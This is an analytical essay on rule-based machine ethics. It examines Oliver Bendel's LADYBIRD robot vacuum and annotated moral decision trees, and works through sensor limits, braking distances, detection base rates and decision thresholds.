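# Rule-Based Machine Ethics from Sensors and Decision Logic: What Can Be Built and Where It Stops

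## What rule-based machine ethics is and what is claimed for it

A robot vacuum cleaner sucks up crumbs and fluff, along with spiders and beetles that are too slow to get away. In 2014 Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist at the School of Business FHNW in Switzerland, published a design study for a model that would spare some of these animals. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes how the robot would check its path for small animals and stop when it found one. If the owner was at home, the robot could alert them so that they could carry the animal outside. The machine is named after ladybirds because many people like them, they crawl slowly, and they eat aphids.

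Bendel concedes that animal welfare on the living-room floor can seem absurd. The example is still useful because it is about as easy as a moral task for a machine can get. The robot has one job, most people would consider a mistake minor, and the rule can be stated in one sentence. Some researchers hold that a machine like this needs only sensors already on the market and explicit rules, with no further advance in artificial intelligence.

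### Rules written in advance and behaviour learned from examples

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines whose own decisions take moral considerations into account. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, distinguish it from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. Anderson and Anderson, in the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*, illustrate the difference with vacuum cleaners. A person pushing an ordinary one can steer it around a beetle. A Roomba, a robot vacuum, moves on its own, so any consideration for the beetle has to be built in beforehand.

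Designers can build ethics into a machine in two ways. In a top-down approach, people write rules or principles in advance and the program applies them to each case. In a bottom-up approach, the program acquires its behaviour from examples, trial and error, or simulated evolution. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* also mentions hybrids of the two.

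Allen and colleagues see problems with basing machine ethics on either moral theory or training. Philosophers' moral theories often recommend incompatible actions, or none, and some require a calculation that never ends because an action's consequences continue without limit. They think training a machine the way parents raise a child is not much safer, because that process doesn't reliably produce moral adults. A more modest option is to treat ethics as a set of constraints on the program, some absolute and some that may give way to other goals. They call the result "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as each situation fits the constraints its designers predicted.

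The objections to grand theories hardly apply to the vacuum cleaner. The rule "stop for small animals" does not require adding up all future consequences, and within one household it seldom conflicts with another duty. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues more generally that designers should prefer top-down methods where the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers. Bendel's method is top-down in this modest sense. He uses an annotated decision tree, in which yes/no questions lead to actions and the moral and practical reasons are written beside the questions.

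### How much ethics is in the machine

The philosopher James Moor supplied the vocabulary that the field still uses for this question. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes four kinds of agent:

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar are an example, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders.
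- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine pays out the right amount and checks that the account covers it.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor takes his example from fiction: Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
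- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

If harm to insects counts, an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner is an ethical impact agent. A model that stops for ladybirds also has a built-in restraint, which makes it similar to the cash machine. It follows the rule "small animal ahead, so stop" much as the cash machine follows "balance too low, so refuse". Developers can read in the annotation why a ladybird deserves to be spared, but the program runs just as well without that reason.

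Anderson and Anderson report that Moor's earlier work compares an explicit ethical agent to a chess program. A chess program represents the position, lists the legal moves and evaluates each one, and an explicit ethical agent would do the same with a moral situation. In the ladybird case, by contrast, the designer has already done the evaluating, and the machine only has to detect which of the prepared cases it is in.

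However, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree, so a decision tree with many moral questions could be closer to being an explicit agent than a tree with one. Moor thought that anyone who aims only at implicit agents is "content with too little". Philosophers dispute whether a ladybird rule counts as ethics at all, but engineers don't need to resolve that dispute to test whether the robot stops.

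### From sensor to action

Whatever name it gets, a machine of this type has to complete four steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. **Sensors measure.** A camera records light, an ultrasound sensor times an echo, a colour sensor registers which wavelengths a surface reflects. None of these readings is yet a fact about an animal.
2. **Software turns the measurements into facts.** It reports that something lies ahead, that the thing is an animal, that the animal is small. Some of these are morally relevant facts, meaning facts that change what the machine ought to do.
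3. **Decision logic picks an action.** These are the explicit rules that lead from facts to a choice: if the object is an animal and small enough for the robot to suck in, stop.
4. **The machine acts.** The motors halt, and a message may go to the owner.

The steps fail in different ways, and fixing one does not fix the others. Bendel gives the example of a red piece of pizza with dots on it. If the software identifies it as a ladybird, the decision logic will apply its rule correctly and leave the pizza on the carpet. Even with perfect recognition, the decision tree may lack the right branch. A designer who thought only of insects may have written no rule for an injured lizard that escaped from its terrarium, another of Bendel's cases. The robot may also decide correctly to stop but brake too slowly to prevent harm.

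Moral relevance also depends on the machine's build. Nearly everyone thinks a cat matters more than a ladybird, but the robot need not stop to save a cat's life, because a cat doesn't fit into the suction opening. The decision tree includes size only because the harm this machine can do to an animal depends on the animal's size.

### "Possible without further ado"

Bendel makes the strongest claim of feasibility in his 2017 paper. He writes that the modelling showed that a simple moral machine of this type is possible "without further ado", given suitable sensors and analysis programs.

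At that point the evidence was a diagram and a list of components. Bendel's school had only just advertised the student project that was to build the prototype. His paper from the previous year, *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, is more cautious. It requires that every question in a tree be unambiguous and that the available technology be able to answer it, then sets that issue aside as outside its subject. It closes by saying that the sensor systems on which the decisions rest "have to be improved". The two papers are hard to reconcile unless "without further ado" refers mainly to the rules. It is easy to write "Is it an animal?" in a box on a diagram, but the diagram doesn't show how often a robot under a sofa will get the answer right.

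Bendel proposed combining three techniques that he counted as available technology: a colour sensor to detect red or yellow, pattern recognition to measure the size and spacing of the dots on the wings, and image recognition to identify the whole animal. The colour check is a simple measurement, but image recognition that can distinguish a beetle from a crumb is in practice a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. The proposal therefore already used AI for sensing, and "rule-based" describes only how the machine chooses its action. The claim is that the machine needs no *further advance* in AI, which is much weaker than claiming that it needs no AI.

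### Simple and complex moral machines

Bendel limits the claim to simple moral machines, which he defines as autonomous or partly autonomous systems that follow a few simple rules in the standard situations they were developed for. His definition also includes systems that decide correctly by observing and by analysing stored cases, so it does not exclude learning. Complex moral machines have to handle many morally charged situations. His examples are self-driving cars in accidents with people and military drones that kill selected targets. He offers the two terms as a rough guide and draws no exact line between them.

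His many candidates for the simple kind include a wind turbine that shuts down when birds approach, a drone that does not photograph people, a 3D printer that will not print gun parts, and a chatbot that responds properly when a user announces suicide plans.

On Bendel's account, a complex machine can become a simple one if the designer narrows its task. Simplicity in his sense therefore depends at least as much on the task as on the machine. One example is a self-driving car, considered only for how it brakes for animals. It brakes hard for any human being as a fixed rule, so it never has to compare the worth of two people. It also avoids larger animals and gives special consideration to rare species, but it ignores insects because braking for them would leave it hardly able to move in the warmer seasons.

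Excluding hard cases from the design is sensible engineering, but they can still occur on the road. A car that brakes for a deer with another car close behind is again making a decision about people. Bendel says that emergency braking must always take tailgating cars into account, but this makes the task less simple, and that simplicity justified the short list of rules. The vacuum cleaner is a better example than the car because such conflicts rarely arise in a living room.

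Limiting the machine to the home also helps with moral disagreement. Anderson and Anderson advise against autonomous machines in areas where ethicists disagree about correct behaviour, and people disagree about how to treat spiders. Bendel replies to objections of this kind that a household machine needs no universal ethics. The robot does what its owner would do, and manufacturers can sell different versions to customers who want their spiders gone. This answer works only if the owner's view is the only one that counts. Someone who thinks that an insect's life matters in its own right will not accept that the buyer settles the question. The answer also plainly fails once the machine's behaviour affects another person, such as a guest or a patient.

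### Three claims and the evidence for each

"Such machines are possible" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The **narrow claim** is that someone can build such a machine for one task. A single working example proves it, even if the machine works only on a clean floor under good light. A decision tree on paper is not enough, because it doesn't show that the machine can get the information it needs at each branch.

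The **reliability claim** is that the machine works dependably in real surroundings. One successful demonstration is almost no evidence for this. Testing it requires counting how often the robot misses an animal and how often it mistakes something else for one, over many hours in ordinary homes with dim corners, patterned carpets and species the developers never tried. Bendel himself raises several relevant worries as open questions, which a better diagram cannot answer. Measurements may be uncertain, conditions may be difficult, people may deliberately fool the sensors, and the part of the program that runs the robot may conflict with the moral part.

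The **extension claim** is that the method carries over to robots that deal with people. Success with beetles is weak evidence for it. Anderson and Anderson give one reason by comparing a cash machine with a robot that cares for the elderly. Designers can anticipate everything the cash machine might do, so they can build in safeguards. The care robot has to weigh several ethical factors, sometimes in situations its designers did not foresee.

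A demonstration video shows a simple robot that does little more than set and give reminders. It asks an elderly woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show it the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of taking it. Meanwhile, a relative watches over the internet, and nothing in the video indicates that she knows. Whether the robot behaves acceptably depends on whether she is a competent adult and has agreed to the surveillance. A camera can recognise a pillbox, but no sensor on the market can measure whether she has consented.

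Bendel does not make the full extension claim. Straumann (2016), in *Menschenleben sind keine Rechengrösse* ("Human lives are not a quantity to calculate with"), quotes a newspaper interview in which Bendel calls the car unsuitable for practical machine ethics, at least where human lives are at stake. Much of his work since then has continued to focus on animals. Robophilosophy's *More and More Animal-Friendly Machines* (2026) reports that he spoke in Dublin in August 2026 in favour of a separate discipline of animal-machine interaction.

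Yet his list of simple moral machines includes the chatbot for suicidal users, and his school built one, called GOODBOT. Its rules are simple. It escalates through several levels, gives the emergency number for the user's country, and hands over to a human being. A user's life may be at stake, and the rules work only if the software can tell a real announcement of suicide from a quoted song lyric, which they don't help it do.

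## How a moral decision tree is built and run

In 2016 Bendel set out an eight-step procedure for using a tree of questions to turn an ordinary machine into a simple moral machine. He writes that the procedure has proved itself, but he bases this on his experience with his own earlier designs rather than on a test. One of those designs, a drone that photographs plants and wildlife, can illustrate all eight steps.

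1. Choose the machine. The designer checks whether it is simple, at least in part, and whether it makes decisions with moral consequences. A robot exploring a volcano crater or the surface of Mars seldom does. A drone over a public park does.
2. Pick one task. Drones can also carry goods, but this tree covers photography and nothing else. A machine with several tasks needs several trees.
3. State the goal. Should the machine save lives, or prevent injuries too? Should it protect people or animals? The drone should take no pictures of people and should not put animals under stress.
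4. List the endpoints, which are the actions the machine can choose between. The drone can take no photograph, photograph from a great height, or photograph from different heights.
5. Write the root question, which the machine answers first. Bendel prefers questions with yes or no answers. For the drone, the root question is whether the thing in front of the camera is a human being.
6. Add further questions. If the thing is not human, is it an animal, a plant or an object? If it is an animal, is it a bird? The drone must keep clear of birds in flight and must not photograph them close up.
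7. Write the reasons beside the questions. Bendel sorts these annotations into moral, economic and operational ones, numbers them within each kind, and lets the designer rank them. Only the moral annotations are obligatory.
8. Check the finished tree for loops, dead ends and other errors, and ask whether the result is plausible.

Listing the endpoints before the questions is sensible because it confines the tree to things the machine can physically do. Bendel (2022), in *Passive, Active, and Proactive Systems and Machines for the Protection and Preservation*, describes a good action in which a drone finds a fawn in a field, the combine harvester stops, and a robot carries the fawn to safety. He says that the robot's part is not yet technically feasible, so human helpers carry the fawn. A tree designed for a harvester today could therefore end a branch with "stop and call a person", but not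 with "carry the fawn away".

The designer goes back and forth between questions and annotations. An assumption suggests a question, the question needs a reason, and the reason may turn out to be weak. Bendel's example is the drone's question about plants. A designer might assume that drones hardly affect plants and let the drone approach them freely, but Bendel mentions newer research suggesting that plants can receive signals and communicate. If that research holds up, a designer who wrote the assumption down knows which branch to reconsider, instead of having to find the assumption in unexplained code.

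Bendel asks the designer to annotate the tree with written explanations and, if possible, justifications, but he sets no standard for the justifications. The final check is mostly formal. It finds a question with no "no" branch or a path that leads back to where it started, but it can miss a wrong action at the end of a branch.

### A cat, a ladybird and a crumb

The LADYBIRD tree covers one task, suction. Written as pseudocode, which is a program in plain words, the questions Bendel describes come to this:

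```
if nothing lies in the path:
    keep vacuuming
else if the object is not an animal:
    keep vacuuming
else if the animal is too large for the suction opening:
    do not shut down
else if the animal is a spider, woodlouse or fly:
    keep vacuuming
else:
    stop, and tell the owner if the owner is at home
```

Suppose a cat is lying in the path. Something is there and it is an animal, but it is too large for the opening, so the robot does not shut down. Robot vacuums already detect obstacles and steer around them, separately from the moral tree. Bendel would also like the robot not to harass cats and dogs needlessly, but that is a different goal from not killing them and would need its own question and endpoint.

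The first two answers for a ladybird are the same as for the cat. Unlike the cat, the ladybird fits into the opening, and it is not on the list of exceptions, so the robot stops. A crumb is not an animal, so it leaves the tree at the second question and ends up in the dust container. If the software wrongly classifies the ladybird as "not an animal", the ladybird ends up there too.

Bendel's model includes further factors for lifeless objects, which the listing leaves out. He points out that a robot able to identify what it is about to suck up would also be useful when jewellery or money has fallen on the floor. A designer could add the question "Is it valuable?" and have it lead to "stop". In the program, this question would look exactly like the one about animals, and only the annotation would show that one rule protects a living thing and the other protects property. This is why Bendel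 makes the moral annotations obligatory. In his view, the moral machine results, "in a certain sense", from making such considerations explicit.

Turning the tree into software is not hard. *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* (Bendel, 2019) reports that three business informatics students adapted it for their prototype and wrote the rules in Java. But the tree doesn't represent time, so the programmer has to add it. *Toward animal-friendly robots* (2018), a press release from the publisher De Gruyter about another of Bendel's papers, describes a robot that stops vacuuming until the ladybird has moved on. To do that, the program has to keep returning to the root question while the motor is off. Nothing in the five branches records how long the robot has been waiting, so it would wait indefinitely for a dead ladybird unless the programmer adds a timer and decides what should happen when it runs out.

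Bendel also considers a different endpoint, in which the robot collects ladybirds in a separate container and the owner releases them outdoors. The robot would not have to stop, but it might injure the insects while collecting them. The designer has to make this moral choice between endpoints before the robot runs.

### Braking for animals and the 40 metres

Bendel applies the same procedure to a car, narrowing the task from driving to braking. The root question is whether there is an object in the lane less than 40 metres ahead. The car makes an emergency stop for people. Its response to animals depends on the species, and it doesn't brake for insects or molluscs. It brakes for lifeless objects only if they are large, because hitting them could damage the car and endanger the passengers. Bendel notes that a nail can also do considerable damage. A designer could add a branch for nails, but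 Bendel thinks it reasonable to leave some things out to keep the tree manageable.

Bendel exempts insects for an economic reason, to keep the car moving. A ladybird on the road has whatever moral claim it has on the carpet, and the only difference is that sparing it would hold up the car. Bendel says he set this priority in advance. He weighed insect lives against mobility before he drew the tree, and the running program contains only the result.

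The 40 metres can be checked with school physics. A car moving at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* while its system reacts for a time *t*. It then covers *v*²/(2*a*) while the brakes slow it at a constant deceleration *a*. The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

We assume the system needs half a second to recognise the object and apply the brakes. We also assume the car decelerates at 8 m/s² on a dry road, which is realistic with good tyres, and at 5 m/s² on a wet one.

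| Speed | Reaction distance | Braking distance, dry | Total, dry | Total, wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 4.3 m | 8.5 m | 11.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 12.1 m | 19.0 m | 26.2 m |
| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 48.2 m | 62.1 m | 91.0 m |

At 50 km/h, 40 metres is more than enough. At 100 km/h it is too short even on a dry road, and a faster computer would not help because braking alone takes 48 metres. A car that began to respond at 40 metres would still be doing about 68 km/h when it hit the person. On these assumptions, the fixed value is long enough up to about 78 km/h. But at 30 km/h the car would make an emergency stop for a pedestrian 40 metres away, although it could wait until the gap was about 9 metres, and by then the pedestrian may well have crossed.

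Bendel writes that a formula should replace the fixed 40 metres, because that distance may be too short at high speeds and too long at low ones. This change fits easily into a decision tree, because the root question becomes whether there is an object in the lane within the car's current stopping distance, which still has a yes-or-no answer. However, the car now needs an estimate of how slippery the road is, and it has to recognise objects from much further away.

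Bendel's idea that the car could adjust its braking to an animal's type, age and health looks optimistic given these numbers. At 100 km/h a car covers 40 metres in 1.4 seconds, and the software would have to judge within that time whether a deer is old or ill. His more practical proposal, in *Toward animal-friendly robots*, is that the car should recognise warning signs for toad migration, hedgehogs and deer, and adapt, for example by slowing down. Slowing from 100 to 50 km/h cuts the stopping distance by more than two thirds. Road signs are also much easier to recognise than toads because they are designed to be seen from moving cars.

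### Why ten to twenty questions

Bendel thinks a designer can manage a tree of 10 to 20 questions. His reasons are that a tree of that size fits on a screen and that each additional question adds something the machine must be able to recognise.

A tree with no questions has one endpoint, because the machine always does the same thing. Each new yes/no question replaces one endpoint with two, so a tree with *n* questions has *n* + 1 endpoints. The LADYBIRD listing, for example, has four questions and five endpoints.

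Twenty independent yes/no facts can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. The tree's 21 endpoints have to cover all of them, at an average of about 50,000 combinations each. This is possible because one answer can make the other questions irrelevant. If nothing lies in the robot's path, it doesn't matter whether the owner is at home or which species live in the house. Answering "no" to whether anything is in the path therefore covers half of the combinations, or 524,288.

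Whoever draws such a tree assumes that combinations of answers leading to the same endpoint don't differ in any way that matters morally. On a living-room floor this is mostly true. It is less plausible where several considerations count and none is decisive. If a machine should stop whenever at least three out of five considerations favour stopping, a strict tree, in which branches never rejoin, needs 19 questions because it has to repeat the same ones on different branches. With seven considerations and a majority of four, it needs 69. A program that counts the considerations could apply either rule in a line or two. Decision trees are good for rules in which one fact usually decides the case, and they work well for Bendel in large part because of the tasks he chose.

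### Whose morality the tree contains

The designer also has to decide whose opinions the endpoints express. Bendel says that for a household machine, they should be the owner's. He is responding to an objection he says he often hears, that moral machines need a global ethics and must therefore fail. He compares the market for such machines to that for fair-trade and organic products, where customers buy according to their convictions.

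The owner needs some way to tell the machine what those convictions are. Bendel has suggested that manufacturers could sell different versions or modify the machine for the customer at the time of purchase. He has also suggested a "kill button" that could allow the machine to suck up particular kinds of animal. His most developed suggestion is the "morality menu", a display that lists rules of behaviour with a slider to switch each one on or off.

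*The CARE-MOMO Project* (2022), a collection of notices about Bendel's work, traces the menu back to 2018, when he sketched one for LADYBIRD and one for a voice assistant that makes reservations for its owner. Three students then built a working menu for a chatbot called MOBO. The user can switch on or off nine rules that determine, for example, whether MOBO pays compliments, shows prejudice or makes threats. A bachelor's thesis at the same university added a file format for moral rules, so that people could record their preferences and transfer them to a machine.

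In a decision tree, a slider works like a question that the owner has answered in advance. The LADYBIRD line about spiders, woodlice and flies could be a slider. It is easy to program, but it makes recognition and testing harder. A robot that spares ladybirds and removes spiders has to tell species apart, whereas a robot that spares all small animals only has to tell animals from dirt. The designer also has to check that every combination of settings produces consistent behaviour, and nine switches, as in MOBO, allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

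The exception for spiders also contradicts the robot's animal-friendly purpose, as Bendel admits. *Toward animal-friendly robots* defends such exceptions by arguing that absolute moral rules need not apply consistently if, for example, there is good reason to want a house free of vermin. That is a fair defence for cockroaches in the kitchen or moths in the wardrobe, but one spider in a corner does no damage, so the exception there reflects only the owner's dislike of spiders.

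Bendel's reply defeats the objection as he reports it. A program needs a definite rule, but it runs the same whether or not everyone accepts that rule. Owner settings also make one kind of test easier. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, who call for shared benchmarks for machine ethics, write that the field has to accommodate the lack of uniquely correct answers across cultures and contexts. With a morality menu, testers who disagree about spiders can still agree on whether the robot followed its settings. But this tests only obedience, so a robot with a cruel setting could pass.

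The reply still fails when the owner's choice harms another person. In the two menus that Bendel sketched in 2018, a bad choice for the vacuum cleaner harms insects, which many people will accept, but a bad choice for the voice assistant harms the restaurant employee who answers the phone and never saw the menu. Even within one household, two residents may want the slider in different positions. The comparison with fair trade has the same weakness. A fair-trade label lets customers do more for farmers than the law requires, but it doesn't follow that customers' preferences should be farmers' only protection.

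Bendel and Marc Heimann moved the menu to a care robot, the Lio made by F&P Robotics. The person receiving care uses the sliders to decide how the robot should treat her. This is better than letting the buyer choose, since she is the one most affected. But Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, asks how long a care system should wait before it informs relatives or a medical service that someone has not moved. The relatives also have an interest in the answer, and they have no say when only the patient sets the sliders.

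Self-driving cars are the clearest case of machines that affect the wider population and not just their users. Misselhorn argues that establishing democratically legitimate laws for the design of such machines, or restricting their development if necessary, is a political task. A car owner who loves animals might want the car to brake hard for every hedgehog, but the driver behind has not agreed to that risk. The car's decision tree can still be a list of yes/no questions with annotations, but the owner should no longer choose its endpoints.

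### Drawbacks of the method

Bendel himself lists several weaknesses of annotated trees. The back-and-forth between questions and reasons can produce redundant branches, and designers can model more than they need. This makes the machine harder to build, because it needs a way to answer even a superfluous question. The list of endpoints can also be misleading. A car may be able to brake at many different strengths, but the right action may not be among them.

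A comment box also has very little room for argument, so Bendel suggests putting the detailed reasoning in a separate document, which could refer to ethical theories and to the culture in which the machine will be used. He concedes that this makes the model harder to take in as a whole. Philosophers may complain that the method ignores their theories and encourages people to build things with only a layman's understanding of ethics. Bendel accepts that risk, but he thinks the simplicity is also an advantage because it makes moral machines less intimidating and easier to put into practice. He is probably right in the case of the ladybird, since a designer doesn't have to choose between duty ethics and consequentialism to decide that the robot should stop. The choice would matter much more if the two theories recommended different endpoints.

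Bendel criticizes the method for relying on things a machine can measure, such as an animal's size, species and rarity. Human morality, he writes, also involves instinct and empathy, and many people would rather drive over a giant tarantula than a newborn kitten. He doesn't want developers to ignore such feelings, but he also sees a chance to make the discussion more rational, since ugly or rare animals deserve protection too. A tree could encode either view, because "Is it a kitten?" and "Is it rare?" are both yes/no questions. If the tarantula belongs to a rare species, the order of the two questions may determine which animal the car protects. Someone has to choose that order, and the method offers no guidance on how.

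A designer can also let an algorithm build the tree from examples. Bendel mentions Meisam Azad-Manjiri's 2014 architecture for moral agents, which is based on a standard learning algorithm called C4.5. Such an algorithm starts with cases that people have labelled, say with "stop" or "carry on". It finds the question that best separates the two labels, splits the cases by their answers, and repeats the process within each group. If the cases include ladybirds, beetles, crumbs and red pieces of pizza, "Is it an animal?" will separate them better than "Is it red?", so it comes first in the tree.

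People can still read the resulting tree, and Bendel quotes Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that learners based on decision trees are much more transparent to programmers. But the algorithm gives no reasons for the questions it chooses. If all the ladybirds in the examples happened to sit on a pale carpet, it might choose the colour of the carpet as its first question. A person would have to read the tree, notice that carpet colour has no moral importance, and remove the question. People also still make the moral judgements, one case at a time, when they label the examples.

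## From sensor readings to morally relevant facts

The machine needs a yes or no answer to the question "Is it an animal?" before it can go on to the next branch of the decision tree. Its sensors supply only numbers, such as a distance in centimetres or the brightness of one point in an image. Software combines many of these numbers into an estimate, for instance a probability of 0.7 that the object ahead is an animal. Someone then has to decide whether 0.7 counts as a yes. The decision tree doesn't show the estimate or this decision.

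### What each sensor measures

Each kind of sensor responds to a different physical quantity, and most of them barely register a ladybird.

A colour sensor measures how strongly a surface reflects light of different wavelengths. Bendel writes that digital systems can clearly tell red, yellow, green and blue apart. A red beetle and a red button give much the same reading.

An ultrasonic sensor sends out a sound pulse too high for people to hear and times the echo. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so the echo from an object 30 cm away arrives after a little under two milliseconds. BBC Science Focus' *The hidden AI tech that’s packed into robot vacuums* lists these among the sensors that current robots may carry. They work well for chair legs and cats, but less well for very small objects. At 40 kHz, a common frequency, the sound waves are about 8.6 mm long, and objects that small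 return only a weak echo.

Infrared sensors send out invisible light and measure what comes back. Some point downwards and measure the distance to the floor to keep the robot from falling down stairs, as Ingenia's *Robotic vacuum cleaners* explains. Lidar measures distance precisely by timing the reflected pulses of an infrared laser. Structured light projects an infrared pattern onto the area ahead, and distortions in the pattern reveal the shape of whatever is there. A lidar beam from the top of the robot would pass well above a ladybird. Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026*, a ranking by a business that reviews vacuum cleaners, points out that a lidar unit mounted there sits several inches above the floor and can miss low objects.

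A thermal sensor passively measures the infrared radiation that every surface gives off according to its temperature, so a cat or a person stands out against a cool floor. A resting ladybird doesn't stand out because it is about as warm as the carpet, and an escaped lizard soon reaches the carpet's temperature too. The sensor also detects a hot mug of tea as clearly as a kitten.

A camera records the brightness and colour of each point in its view. It is the best of these sensors for telling species apart, but it needs light, so some robots carry lamps or infrared LEDs.

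Lanctot's *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*, which describes the methods of the product-testing company RTINGS, distinguishes detecting an obstacle from recognising it. A robot detects an obstacle when it registers something in its path, and recognises it when it identifies what the thing is, usually with a learned model that interprets camera or structured-light images. Recognition is useful even to a robot with no moral purpose. A robot vacuum should keep well clear of pet waste, but if it kept equally clear of shoes it would leave large areas of floor dirty.

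### Colour, dots and the whole animal

Bendel's robot would check an object's colour first, then its dots, and finally the whole image. The dotted red pizza can pass the first two checks, so he wants the robot to take a "final look at the whole thing". The order makes sense because the colour check is quick and rules out most crumbs before the robot analyses a full image.

However, the robot vacuums up any object that fails even one check. Some ladybirds are black with red spots, and a ladybird on its back shows its dark underside, so either could fail the colour check. The sequence of checks is also narrower than the decision tree, which asks whether the object is an animal. Bendel wants the robot to spare caterpillars, other beetles and escaped lizards as well. A brown beetle fails the colour check, so the robot would vacuum it up even though every rule in the tree is correct.

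The dots are also very small. Suppose the camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces an image 1,280 pixels wide. At 50 cm, the image covers a strip one metre wide, so a ladybird 7 mm long takes up about 9 pixels and one of its dots, about a millimetre across, takes up roughly one. At 10 cm, the ladybird takes up 45 pixels and software can measure the dots, but a robot moving at 30 cm per second will reach the animal a third of a second later.

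Bendel mentions phone apps for identifying species as evidence that the technology is ready for mass production. A person using such an app holds the phone still, close to the animal, and centres it in the picture, whereas the robot first has to find the animal from floor level, often under a sofa. *Das LADYBIRD-Projekt* reports that the students' 2017 prototype, built from ready-made modules, could recognise ladybirds "or similar objects" and interrupted its work for them. That supports the narrow claim that a robot can detect ladybirds and stop for them, but it leaves open how many similar objects would also have stopped it.

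### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A detector can miss a ladybird that is there or raise a false alarm by reporting one that isn't. Even when both error rates are low, nearly every stop can be a mistake, because ladybirds are so rare among the things on a floor.

In an invented example, one in 10,000 objects that the robot meets is a ladybird. The detector correctly flags 95% of ladybirds and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, and the robot stops for each flagged object. Among a million objects, it stops for 95 of the 100 ladybirds and for 19,998 of the other 999,900 objects, which is about 210 false stops for each correct one. If the robot meets 100 small objects in a cleaning run, it makes about two false stops per run and meets a ladybird about once in 100 runs.

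Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the probability that an alarm is right is

P(ladybird | alarm) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here that is about 0.47%. The alarm makes a ladybird almost 50 times as likely as before, but the probability is still small because it was very small to begin with.

The usual remedy is a follow-up check. Suppose the robot re-examines every object that set off the detector, using a method that confirms 95% of the ladybirds and wrongly confirms only 1% of the other objects. If the two methods' errors are independent, about 90 ladybirds and 200 other objects remain, so about 31% of the stops are correct. But the robot now misses almost 10% of the ladybirds instead of 5%, because each one has to pass both checks.

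The improvement depends on independence, and there is good reason to doubt it. Colour, dots and overall appearance all depend on the same light and probably on the same camera. The pizza doesn't pass the dot check by chance. It passes because it looks like a ladybird, and that is also why it passed the colour check. Suppose the follow-up check wrongly confirms 30% of the objects that fooled the detector, instead of 1%:

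| Per million objects | Detector alone | Independent follow-up check | Follow-up check fooled by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladybirds spared, out of 100 | 95 | 90 | 90 |
| False stops | 19,998 | 200 | 5,999 |
| Share of stops that are right | 0.5% | 31% | 1.5% |

Dim light can also cause both checks to miss the same ladybirds. In that case the combined miss rate stays below 10%, but only because the follow-up check has fewer new animals to miss.

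A check based on a different physical quantity would help more, and Bendel suggests motion sensors. A robot that waited two seconds to see whether the object moved could rule out pizza crumbs without looking at their colour, but it would also rule out a ladybird that was sitting still.

Errors also accumulate along a branch. If a machine answers each question correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all four questions of the LADYBIRD tree right about 81% of the time. For a path of ten questions, the figure falls to about 60%, which is another reason to keep trees short.

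### The threshold is a moral choice

Since the software gives a probability, the designer needs a threshold above which the robot treats the answer as yes. Let *p* be the probability that the object is an animal worth sparing, C the cost of a needless stop and H the harm of a miss. If the robot stops, it wastes C only when there is no animal, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it carries on, the expected harm is pH. Stopping is better when

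pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, and therefore

**p > C / (C + H)**

If a dead ladybird is exactly as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 50%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and if it is 999 times as bad, 0.1%. A programmer who leaves a two-way classifier at the common default of 50% is therefore assuming that the two are equally bad, probably without noticing.

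In the invented example, an alarm from the detector alone means there is a 0.47% probability that a ladybird is present. Stopping is then worthwhile only to someone who thinks a ladybird's death is more than 210 times as bad as a needless stop. With an independent follow-up check, the death only has to be a little over twice as bad. Better sensors make the moral disagreement less important, because even people who care little about ladybirds would accept the few remaining false stops.

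We can measure part of C, such as the minutes of cleaning lost, but not H, which expresses how much an insect's life matters compared with a clean floor. The tree doesn't show this judgement. Its box reads "Is it an animal?" whether the robot stops at 1% or at 50%, although the two robots will treat ladybirds very differently. An annotation could record the threshold and the reason for it, but Bendel's procedure doesn't require one. If the threshold is too low, an owner tired of false stops may switch the feature off, and then the robot won't spare any ladybirds.

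The formula works only if *p* is a real probability, and a learned model's score often isn't. Suppose a model trained on a collection of pictures, half of which show ladybirds, gives an object a 90% score for being a ladybird. That score may be accurate for the collection, but on a floor where only one object in 10,000 is a ladybird, the probability that the same picture shows one is about 0.09%.

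Bendel suggests Bayesian networks as an alternative to decision trees. A Bayesian network links facts by conditional probabilities, so a designer can keep a probability of 0.7 instead of converting it to a yes early on. This would help when several weak clues point to an animal. The designer would still need C and H to turn the final probability into an action.

### What household robots recognise in 2025 and 2026

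Today's cleaning robots recognise far more than the models Bendel described in 2017, but manufacturers have focused on objects that get stuck in the brushes or make a mess. Lanctot's test room contains shoes, socks, a USB cable, an extension cord, a steel pet bowl and fake pet waste. RTINGS runs the test three times because, according to *Test Bench 1.0*, obstacle avoidance systems don't always perform consistently. Lanctot scores the worst run, which suits a moral machine better than an average would because the robot has only one chance to avoid an animal.

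Vacuum Wars tests how well robot vacuums avoid obstacles on a course of 24 objects, including cords, shoes, fabric, toys and simulated pet waste. It buys the robots itself but earns a commission when readers buy through its links. In mid-2025 it reported that most robots failed at least one of the five tests it used then. In its 2026 ranking, the Eufy Omni S2 avoided all 24 objects, several other models avoided 23, and the Dreame X60 Max Ultra Complete avoided 22.

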